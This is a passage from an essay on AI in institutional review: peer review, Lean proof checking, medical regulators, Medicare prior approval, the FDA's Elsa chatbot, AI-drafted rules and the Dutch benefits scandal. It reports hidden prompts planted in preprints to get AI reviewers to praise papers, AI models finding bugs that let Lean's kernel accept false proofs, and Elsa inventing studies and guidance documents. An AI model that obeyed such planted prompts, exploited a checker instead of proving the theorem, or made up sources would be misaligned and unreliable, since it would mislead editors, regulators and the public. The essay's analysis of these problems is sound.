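The AI system seems to help much more with correcting papers than with selecting them. Of the reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6% agreed that it had found problems a human would have had trouble catching, and 49.4% that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was that it judged novelty and importance poorly. In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues used a different language model to plant 783 flaws in published papers, and the system found 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of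 those concerning significance. Because a model wrote the flaws and the results were scored automatically, real mistakes might be harder or easier to find.

Only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. The rest may have been influenced without noticing. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no control group to show whether the reviews changed decisions. Some respondents objected on principle that AI undermines the trust and human effort that give peer review its value. Others feared that authors would start writing to please the AI, or that reviewers would lose their skill.

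### Hidden instructions and the rules on AI reviewing

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints (papers posted before peer review) contained hidden instructions asking AI systems for a favourable review. Their authors worked at 14 universities in eight countries. A human reader would not notice the instructions, but a chatbot given the file would process them with the rest of the paper.

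The trick works only if a reviewer gives the paper to a chatbot and adopts its reply, so it harms only reviews in which trust has already broken down. One author's defence, that it was a trap for lazy reviewers, is weak because a request for praise rewards the author and does not expose the reviewer to the editor. The organisers of ICML 2026, another AI conference, did set such a trap. They hid markers in the submitted papers that would leave telltale phrases in a chatbot's review, and rejected nearly 500 papers whose authors had agreed not to use AI when reviewing and then used it.

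Funders have the strictest rules. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, mainly because uploading an application breaches its confidentiality. The same year, the National Science Foundation told its reviewers not to upload proposals to tools it had not approved. Among journals, Science barred reviewers from generating reviews with AI, while Springer Nature asked them not to upload manuscripts and to declare any AI support. Conferences have been more permissive. ICLR 2026 allowed AI if reviewers disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. ICML 2026 had two policies, one that banned AI and one that let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their reviews.

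Confidentiality is a good reason to keep manuscripts out of commercial chatbots, but it would not rule out a secure system like AAAI's. A ban also has little effect if nobody can detect violations. The more lasting reason for limits is that peer review certifies papers for their readers. The rules mostly govern what reviewers tell editors, so readers of a published paper seldom learn whether a person examined it. AAAI's labelled review is better because everyone involved knew which assessment came from the AI and could weigh it accordingly.

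### What a proof checker verifies

More careful review does not help much when AI produces papers faster than people can read them. This happened first in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 unsolved problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). At two weeks per manuscript, one referee would take about 28 years to read them all.

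Mathematicians, unlike researchers in other fields, can write a proof in a formal language and have a program verify that every line follows from the axioms and the lines before it. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean relies on a small trusted component called the kernel, which must accept every proof. The check does not depend on how the proof was found or whether its author is usually right, so an AI system with a terrible track record and no ability to explain itself can still produce a proof that everyone should accept. For this one kind of question, people can check the AI's result without following its reasoning or deferring to it.

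Anyone who checks a proof in Lean has to rely on its kernel, the program that accepts or rejects the proof. In 2026 AI models proved very good at finding bugs in the kernel, including some that would let it accept a false proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels in response, so that a mistake in one should show up as a disagreement with another. Claude, closely supervised by Breitner, wrote a machine-checked proof that one of them, con-leche, accepts only consistent mathematics. This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Bugs could also remain in the software used to build con-leche, though a second version in another programming language reduces that risk. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture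 about prime numbers, when it appeared in November 2026.

Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in the kernel unless someone asked it to, though some people had worried that agents would do this instead of finding a proof. The larger weakness is outside the kernel, in the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives Fermat's last theorem as an example. The theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right but uses "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean would still accept it as a well-formed statement. It would reject any proof of it, but it would accept a proof of a true statement that differs slightly from the one people care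 about.

A Lean expert can spot that mistake at once, but recent results are much harder to inspect. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what its statement means, and the Xena blog's author knew of nobody who had carefully checked the crucial ones. Running the check can also be difficult. Anthropic asked him to look at a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's last theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He could check it only after Anthropic gave him access to a 96-core machine. An outside check is less independent if the company under examination has to supply the equipment, though anyone else with a large computer could repeat it.

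### The October manuscripts

About 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, so roughly 400 had none. OpenAI withdrew three of those the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and broken a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026). The 0.4% withdrawal rate is a poor guide to how many errors there are, because hardly anyone could have read the other manuscripts in a day.

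The Lean code was not a guarantee for the others either. Xena counted 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but it published the code next to the paper, and a hurried reader could easily have assumed that the code verified the paper. By mid-November, nobody had systematically compared many of the papers with their code, though Xena saw no reason to expect them to fail.

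The release moved work from the company to the mathematicians. A group of professional mathematicians that campaigns against AI in the field complained that nobody had asked for this work, called the release a display of power, and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it welcomed scrutiny and would fix or withdraw papers with errors. Mathematicians had already accused the company of research misconduct in August. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said then that OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of its results and met the standards expected of human mathematicians.

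Authors could take back some of the burden of checking proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify a paper in Lean. A journal could then require the Lean code with every submission. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several leading experts on Lean, supports formalising mathematics on a large scale but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A huge library whose definitions nobody had checked would be a poor foundation for later proofs.

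### A committee for one theorem

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, received much closer attention. Physicists use the theory constantly, but nobody had proved that its quantum version exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. OpenAI took its proof to five physicists and mathematicians, who formed a committee chaired by David Gross to assess it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that in early November the committee was comparing the formal definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

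In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the company had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it built on. A kernel could not have detected this, because credit has no bearing on whether a proof is valid.

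The committee also frustrated mathematicians who wanted to check the proof themselves, because it withheld the material while it worked. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported that the Lean version would come out first and the 1,147 pages of ordinary mathematics later. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, reported that the Lean version came out on 10 November with a part still missing.

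Douglas and colleagues defended a short delay, arguing that it lets a proof appear together with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they accepted that a group should not set the policy on delays that it applies itself, and they wanted physicists to decide the policy in an open discussion. Until then they would delay nothing, so they released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed. The issue was legitimacy more than mathematics. Nobody seriously doubted that the five were competent to judge the proof, but that did not give them the right to decide when everyone else could see it.

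### What is left for referees

If a paper comes with complete Lean code, a referee no longer has to search the proof for missing cases. She still has to establish that the formal theorem matches the one in the abstract, that the paper credits earlier work, and that the result matters. Reviewers at AAAI thought the AI did worst at similar tasks. Newer models may well do them better, but there is no equivalent of Lean's proof-checking kernel to confirm this, so an editor who delegates these tasks to AI has to rely on its track record.

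Someone also has to understand the proof. A theorem can be certain while nobody knows why it is true, and mathematicians read proofs partly to learn methods they can use elsewhere. The Yang–Mills committee plans meetings to help physicists understand the result. Referees could do something similar on a small scale by refusing a paper until its authors, or the people who submit it for an AI, can explain the main idea. This would slow publication but maintain the number of people who can notice a wrong definition.

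Most other fields cannot use proof checkers, because a checker needs a precise statement and agreed starting points. In the car accident case that GPT-5 decided, someone could write Wyoming's fixed rule in a formal language. To formalise South Dakota's "most significant relationship" standard, a programmer would have to decide which relationships count and how much, which is the judge's job. Lawyers often go to court because they disagree, and even with Yang–Mills theory, where physicists already largely agreed on the concept, experts needed weeks to confirm that a formal statement matched it.

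A proof checker also can't establish the facts that an argument relies on. It could confirm that a man is guilty if the camera footage shows him entering the flat, but not that the footage shows him. It could verify the statistics in a drug trial, but not whether the patients took the pills. Formal proof does suit some parts of these fields. A regulator could require a machine-checked proof that the software in an insulin pump never exceeds a maximum dose, although doctors would still have to find out from patients what that maximum should be.

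## Observed use in medical bodies and regulators

Patients rely on a licensed doctor for a diagnosis because no program can confirm one the way Lean's kernel confirms a proof. State medical boards in the United States and the General Medical Council (GMC) in the UK can revoke a doctor's licence after a serious mistake. These bodies have begun to tell doctors how to handle advice from AI, but much less is known about how they use AI themselves.

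### What licensing bodies expect of doctors

The American boards belong to the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose main policy on AI is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). Under this policy, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to give a reason for doing so. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care, "no matter how positive the outcome". A doctor who departs from the AI's advice should record why and be prepared to defend the choice if the patient does badly.

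The policy calls for reasons in both cases but slightly favours the AI, because under it a doctor's reason for disagreeing should generally be that the advice would not meet the standard of care. Often several treatments meet that standard. If a man with early prostate cancer prefers monitoring to surgery, for example, his doctor has a good reason to reject a recommendation of surgery, even though surgery would also meet the standard.

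The federation does not want to ban systems that are too complex for anyone to follow, since they may help patients. It still expects the doctor to offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how the system reached its output. With an opaque system, this may amount to asking for a guess, and the doctor could use a plausible guess to defend a bad decision as easily as a good one. She could give a better reason by pointing to things she can check, for example that the system did well in tests on similar patients and that she looked for anything it might have missed about this one.

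The GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* also holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, but adds that anyone who created, tested or updated a tool, whether a developer, an employer or a doctor, stays responsible for that work once the tool is in use. Doctors must also report incidents in which software puts someone at risk. The GMC cannot enforce developers' responsibilities because a separate agency regulates medical devices. American boards cannot enforce them either, because they can discipline only licence holders.

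Guidance for people who use AI in British health and social care is limited, according to a document published in April 2026 by the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health regulators. It leaves open how far a professional should rely on, question or ignore an AI recommendation.

Digital Health's *GMC study reveals doctors’ views on the use of AI in medicine* (2025) reports that 29% of nearly 1,000 British doctors surveyed had used some form of AI in the past year. Researchers then interviewed 17 doctors who had used it. According to the GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, these doctors recognised the risks but felt confident about managing them. The sample is small and probably favourable to AI. Confidence is also weak evidence of skill, since even very experienced radiologists lost much of their accuracy when Dratsch and colleagues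 gave them wrong suggestions.

### Advice that nobody can reconstruct

Suppose a program advises a doctor to send a man with chest pain home. She agrees, and he has a heart attack that night. A year later, the medical board wants to know whether she acted reasonably. The hospital kept the recommendation but not the data behind it. The supplier has updated the program twice since then, so it may give different advice if an investigator enters the details again. The doctor cannot explain why the program recommended discharge and the board cannot find out, so the board can judge her only by her own notes.

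The board could then punish her for a fault in the tool that she could not have detected. Or it could clear her because most doctors would have trusted the tool, and then nobody may answer for the harm. MDDUS, which defends British doctors against complaints and claims, warns that adoption of AI may outpace accountability and shift new risks onto doctors. In the United States, Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) similarly argues that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability.

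In its policy, the federation asks developers to design tools that boards can audit. This would help most if hospitals also had to keep a record of the program's version, input and output for each case. An investigator could then rerun the case, changing one detail at a time, to see whether the program makes the same mistake with similar patients. She still would not know how the program reasoned, but she could find out whether the doctor had relied on a tool with a known weakness or one that had worked well until then.

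The campaigners also want boards to require records of when clinicians intervene, override or reject AI output, so that nobody assumes that oversight exists. Such records could suggest that a doctor relies too heavily on the AI. If she receives 500 recommendations from a system that is right 98% of the time, she should expect about ten to be wrong, so if she never overrides it, she has probably followed some bad advice. But ten overrides would not prove that the ten overridden recommendations were the wrong ones, so the board would also need to know how those patients fared.

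Medical boards have even less control when no doctor is involved. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group that will draft recommendations on AI tools, especially those that perform clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. A board's strongest sanction is to take away a licence, which a program does not have. The campaigners would solve this by making a licensed clinician answer for every diagnosis and prescription. That would give the board someone to discipline, but a doctor who signed for thousands of AI prescriptions a day could not really review them, and patients would get the human-washing that Chen and colleagues warned about.

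There is little evidence about the boards' own use of AI. The 2024 policy recommended pilots in which AI would help boards make decisions and identify problems earlier. There seems to be no published count of boards that have tried this. Boards can end a doctor's career, but there also seems to be no test of whether AI makes their disciplinary decisions more accurate or fairer.

### Tumour boards and guideline panels

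Tumour boards have begun to use AI to prepare cases for discussion. Stanford's hospital system, which discusses about 4,000 patients a year at such meetings, said in 2025 that its doctors were using summaries written by a language model. This saves specialists a lot of reading, but it may weaken one of the main advantages of a panel. If the surgeon, the oncologist and the radiologist all start from the same summary, they may all miss a test result it left out. A hospital could reduce this risk by having one member read the original records.

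In the best-known comparison between an AI system and a tumour board, published in 2018, S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues tested IBM's Watson for Oncology on 638 breast cancer cases that a board in Bengaluru, India, had discussed between 2014 and 2016. The system's recommendations agreed with the board's in 93% of cases.

Two features of the method raised this figure. The researchers counted agreement whenever Watson listed the board's treatment as "for consideration", even if Watson recommended something else. They also had the board reconsider every case of disagreement, without seeing Watson's answer, to allow for treatments and guidelines that had appeared since the original decision. The board did not reconsider the cases in which it had agreed with Watson, so any random changes of mind could only increase the agreement.

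In the same year, the health news site STAT reported that IBM's internal documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. A high rate of agreement does not rule these out. Seven per cent of 638 patients is about 45, and a rate of agreement does not distinguish harmless differences of opinion from dangerous errors.

Guideline panels can use AI to sift through research. Suppose a panel starts with 10,000 abstracts, of which 50 describe relevant trials, and its software finds 49 of them. The guideline will be the same if the missing trial is small and agrees with the others, but it may be wrong for patients over 80 if that trial is the only one that included them. The panel could have someone read a random sample of the rejected abstracts, but a sample of 500 would have only about a 5% chance of including the missing trial. In 2025, Cochrane, which produces many of the reviews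 that guideline panels use, and three similar organisations stated that reviewers remain responsible for their reviews, including the decision to use AI. There appears to be little evidence on whether AI has changed what panels recommend.

### Deciding what Medicare will pay for

Patients may not get the treatment their doctors recommend if an insurer refuses to pay. In January 2026 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Traditional Medicare seldom requires approval before treatment, but the pilot adds checks in six states for certain services that Medicare considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators, and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Private companies use AI to help with the checks,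 but only a licensed clinician may refuse a request.

The main dispute is about how Medicare pays the companies, which receive a share of the spending they avert. If a company's share is 10%, it earns up to $600 by refusing a $6,000 procedure and nothing by approving it. Doctors' groups and members of Congress from both parties objected that this rewards wrongful refusals. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted to block funding, but the pilot went ahead.

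Medicare replies that it adjusts the payments for quality, excludes emergency care and lets doctors resubmit a refused request as often as they like. The waste is also real. By Medicare's figures, its spending on skin substitutes rose from $256 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. An increase in wounds is unlikely to explain that rise.

Lazar tolerates opacity in medicine partly because doctor and patient want the same thing. A company that earns money from refusals has a different interest, so patients have less reason to trust its accuracy. The clinician's signature is a limited safeguard, because she may see a recommendation to refuse before forming her own view, and her employer may benefit if she agrees.

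Figures from private plans suggest that appeals would correct only some of the mistakes. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, refused 3.2 million requests for prior approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals and won at least partly in 81.7% of those appeals, so about 306,000 refusals, just under one in ten, were fully or partly reversed. People are probably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the refusals that were not appealed may have been wrong less often, but some of them probably were wrong. The figures do not separate decisions that involved AI from those that did not.

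Medicare could learn more about WISeR by giving independent clinicians a random sample of approvals and refusals, without telling them which were which, and publishing how often they agreed with each company. This would catch errors even where nobody appealed.

### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can be sold, launched a chatbot called Elsa in June 2025 for its whole staff, from scientific reviewers to investigators. The agency said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of trial plans, shorten scientific evaluations and choose facilities to inspect. Staff could also use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write computer code, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026).

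FDA staff disagreed about how well Elsa worked. Some said it was accurate and helpful, while others reported wrong answers (Al-Faruque, *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, 2025). In July, three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). One of CNN's sources considered it unreliable for anything they did not have time to double-check. A reviewer quoted in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies because it made up FDA guidance documents. The made-up documents were believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for them.

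Omissions are harder to notice, as in AI summaries of court hearings. Discoveries in Health Policy's *News items* (2025) quotes another employee's warning that if Elsa condenses 20 pages of drug research into one paragraph, there is no way to know whether it left out something a human reviewer would have thought important.

The government's answers were not very consistent. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, had not heard these specific concerns and stressed that using Elsa was voluntary. The health department told Engadget that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. But Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa could invent studies, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. A department spokesperson told NOTUS that language models "inherently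 hallucinate", so the FDA had added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

The FDA seems not to have published an error rate measured on real reviewing tasks, which would have helped settle the dispute, but it has publicised how many people use AI. In December 2025 it reported that more than 70% of staff had used Elsa voluntarily, and announced AI agents to assist with more complex work, including reviews of products before approval. In April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a congressional committee that over 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. These figures do not measure how much of the reviewing the tools do.

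Elsa's role grew again in May 2026. The FDA had merged more than 40 data sources into a platform called HALO and begun connecting Elsa to it, so that staff could query the data without uploading documents. The agency said that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". This is a demanding promise, because a reviewer who checks the documents Elsa finds must also search for any it missed.

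Athni warns that an error made while combining data could now spread through the whole review, and that reviewers who seldom work with the primary evidence may lose the skill to notice it. The agency may also lack the staff to check for such errors. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them the next month. It has also replaced Anthropic's Claude with Google's Gemini as the model behind Elsa, so what staff learned about the reliability of the early versions may no longer apply.

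FDA officials said in 2026 that AI was not making regulatory decisions, though Hogan Lovells adds that they would not rule it out in future. AI already influences some inspection decisions by helping to identify low-risk facilities for a trial of one-day inspections. These short inspections could make the AI look more accurate than it is, because an inspector with one day will probably find fewer problems than one with a week, which will seem to confirm that the facility was low-risk. The agency could guard against this by fully inspecting a random sample of the facilities that the AI rated low-risk.

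By July 2026 Makary and Walsh had both left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority. But in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) quotes the regulatory specialist Tala Fakhouri as saying it was unclear who was in charge of the agency-wide work. The FDA (2026) was still using such tools in November, but now calls them "super intelligence" because an executive order told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

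### Drafting regulations with AI

The US Department of Transportation plans to use AI to write regulations. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the department had shown its staff how Google's Gemini could draft them, and that the presenter thought it could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules that were "good enough", not perfect or even very good. According to ProPublica, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

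Speed matters because a safety rule that takes five years to write protects nobody during those years. But the department's rules cover aircraft, pipelines and lorries carrying dangerous chemicals, where a badly chosen limit can kill people. Much of a proposed rule also explains the agency's reasons, including the evidence for a limit and why it rejected the alternatives. The public can still learn why the agency acted if officials work out those reasons and ask Gemini to write them up. But if officials choose the limit and Gemini supplies the justification, the public may read reasons that played no part in the choice, and a court reviewing the rule will be testing those same reasons.

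US agencies normally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule, so an engineer who spots a mistake can report it, but officials still have to notice her comment among thousands. The FDA uses AI to organise comments for its staff to review, according to Hogan Lovells. This helps when 5,000 people make the same point. A warning that only one person raises may be the most valuable comment, but it is more likely to get lost.

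### How much government text AI has written

Outsiders have few ways to find out how often officials draft with AI. US agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and government auditors have found the lists incomplete. Atkinson and O'Bryan therefore ran 3,068 published American and Chinese government documents through Pangram's AI-text detector, and presented the results in July 2026. For each source, they calculated the average share of a document's text that the detector classed as AI-generated. The table shows six of the ten sources.

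| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average share of text flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's internet regulator | 100 | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| China's science ministry | 42 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| News from DARPA, a US defence research agency | 13 | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| US Federal Register documents on AI | 86 | No signal | – |
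| News from the White House science office | 5 | No signal | – |

The average for 2026 was 0.05 across the American sources and 0.07 across the Chinese ones. The intervals around these averages overlap almost entirely, so the difference does not show that Chinese officials use AI more. The averages also do not show how AI was used. A score of 0.13 could mean that AI wrote 13% of the documents in full, or that it wrote about 13% of each document.

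In this sample, the text that AI appears to have written was mainly essays and publicity in the US, but in China some of it came from bodies that make or administer policy. China's internet regulator writes many of the country's rules on generative AI, so it may be using the technology in its work on those rules. However, little independent evidence exists on how well the detector works in Chinese.

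US agencies publish their rules in the Federal Register, so the lack of a signal there is somewhat reassuring. But Atkinson and O'Bryan sampled only documents that mentioned AI, which would have excluded most transport rules. They also stopped collecting on 25 April 2026, when a rule drafted with Gemini that winter might not yet have appeared. Even if AI had written none of the 86 documents, it could still have written about one in 30 of all such documents.

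The method also misses any use of AI other than writing the published text. If an FDA reviewer relied on Elsa's summary of a trial and then wrote her own assessment, the assessment would score zero. Atkinson and O'Bryan propose using the scores to decide which agencies to examine more closely, through interviews or comparison with the agencies' disclosures, and that seems reasonable.

### When outsiders can check the result

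The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US encryption standards, has had less difficulty with AI-generated findings than the FDA. NIST chooses its standards in public. Designers submit encryption and signature schemes, and anyone can try to break them and post the result on NIST's forum.

In July 2026 Anthropic used this process to report an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the target, HAWK, as a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The model took about 60 hours to develop and verify the attack, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attack reduced the work needed to recover a secret key in the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. It also reduced the security margin of larger versions, but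 they remained impractical to attack.

Anthropic released code with which anyone could generate a new HAWK-256 key, try to break it, and test whether the recovered key worked, so accepting the result didn't require trusting the model or the company. HAWK's designers, who had good reason to look for a mistake, confirmed the attack and withdrew their scheme.

The results that Anthropic published on 30 November took more expertise to assess. They concerned lattice cryptography, a family of methods that includes HAWK as well as ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the US standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Three of the four papers supported the security of some lattice systems. The fourth described a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026),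 a panel of cryptographers concluded that this attack does not break either standard. They expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST also assessed the results and said on 3 December, in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026), that it remained confident in its standards.

Because the proofs were written in Lean, the cryptographers could concentrate on what the theorems meant for the standards. An attack on one lattice problem may not carry over to the problem a given standard relies on, and even if it does, it may take too long to run. The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps grows much more slowly than exponentially with the size of the problem, but faster than any fixed power of that size. One formula of this type, though not the one for Anthropic's attack,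 is n raised to the power log₂ n. When n is 1,024, that gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ steps, which is far too many to carry out. Someone therefore has to work out how many steps the attack would take at the key sizes people actually use.

Cryptographers outside NIST and Anthropic could do this work because the standards and the papers were both public. Most FDA reviews are harder to check from outside. The files contain trade secrets and patients' records, and outsiders cannot see what a reviewer asked Elsa or what Elsa left out. Even with full access, they could not test a drug's benefits by running a program. The FDA could still allow some outside checking by giving independent scientists, under a duty of confidentiality, a sample of Elsa's summaries with the original documents.

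However, NIST's confidence goes beyond what anyone has proved. The failure of known attacks does not prove that a scheme is strong, because someone may find a better attack. NIST is relying on experts' judgment, as regulators usually do. The advantage is that other experts can see the grounds for that judgment and challenge it.

That advantage disappears when the findings are secret. In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch to post-quantum encryption because of other, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to such findings. They had good reason to, since publishing an attack on encryption that banks and hospitals still use could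 help criminals. Lazar would allow officials to explain a decision like this in private to elected representatives, who would need independent cryptographers to judge whether the explanation was sound.

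## Case reports: public algorithms that cost institutions trust

In four well-known scandals, public bodies relied on software whose results the people affected had no practical way to check, unlike Anthropic's attack on HAWK, which anyone with the company's code could check. The public bodies also mostly ignored these people's objections. Only one of the four systems learned from data, as modern AI does, so the cases help separate harm caused by AI from harm an institution can do with ordinary software.

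### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for low-income families, and reclaims any overpayment later. In 2013 the tax authority, which ran the scheme, began scoring applications by how likely they were to be incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that developers built the model by comparing past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. It also included a self-learning algorithm, which could change how it scored people without anyone reprogramming it. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand.

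Those officials were best placed to catch the model's mistakes, but nobody told them why an application had scored highly. They could check a parent's paperwork for errors, but not whether there had been a good reason to select her. The model may also have reinforced their habits. If officials looked harder at applications from non-citizens, they would find more small errors there, and a model trained on those findings would send them more applications from non-citizens.

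When the model selected a family, payments stopped and the parents had to prove they were entitled to the money. The authority could reclaim everything it had paid, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a late payment to the nursery. If a parent it had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed without investigating that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let her repay in instalments. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue people whether or not they had done anything wrong.

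Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of them, told DutchNews.nl (2021) that in her clients' experience the tax office broke the law by withholding documents. The courts gave parents little help. According to a University of Antwerp summary, the benefits law barred officials from considering whether a repayment was proportionate to the error. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted that strict reading for years, until October 2019.

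The Dutch childcare benefit scandal became public in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the tax office had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. That figure does not show how many of the children would have stayed at home if their parents had not been in debt.

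By October 2026, about 70,000 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 44,000 of them as victims, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The budget was approaching €12 billion. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the government hopes to finish by the end of 2027, but that the foundation handling most claims for further damages was settling about 300 a month in September and needed to settle at least 675. The bill may still grow because a ruling of November 2026 makes the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children. Three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), have asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

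The compensation scheme seems to have made the opposite mistake. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC found the finance ministry had paid €30,000 or more to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. That would total at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry replied that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. No algorithm was involved in this second failure, but again people inside the institution saw the problem and could not get it corrected.

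In *A longitudinal study of decreased trust during the corona pandemic*, van der Heijden and Oberman found that trust in the Dutch government fell from 69% to 29% in the year and a half after the pandemic began. The cabinet resigned in the middle of that period, but there were also lockdowns and a curfew, so it would be wrong to blame the whole fall on the scandal. The average mark out of ten that respondents gave the benefits office fell much less, from 6.72 in 2019 to 6.27 in 2021, and was 6.30 in 2023, according to Dienst Toeslagen's *Fiscale monitor 2023*. It had been lower still, at about 6.0, in 2014 and 2015. Millions of households receive benefits without trouble, so an average can hide the loss of nearly all trust among the families the office accused.

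Some kinds of trust recovered better than others. In the *Fiscale Monitor 2022*, a survey by the tax authority (Belastingdienst) itself, citizens considered the agency more reliable and credible than in 2021, but less so than before 2020. Their views of how fairly and respectfully it treated people had worsened in 2020 and hardly improved since. This fits the research Engel reviewed on how officials treat people.

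### Robodebt

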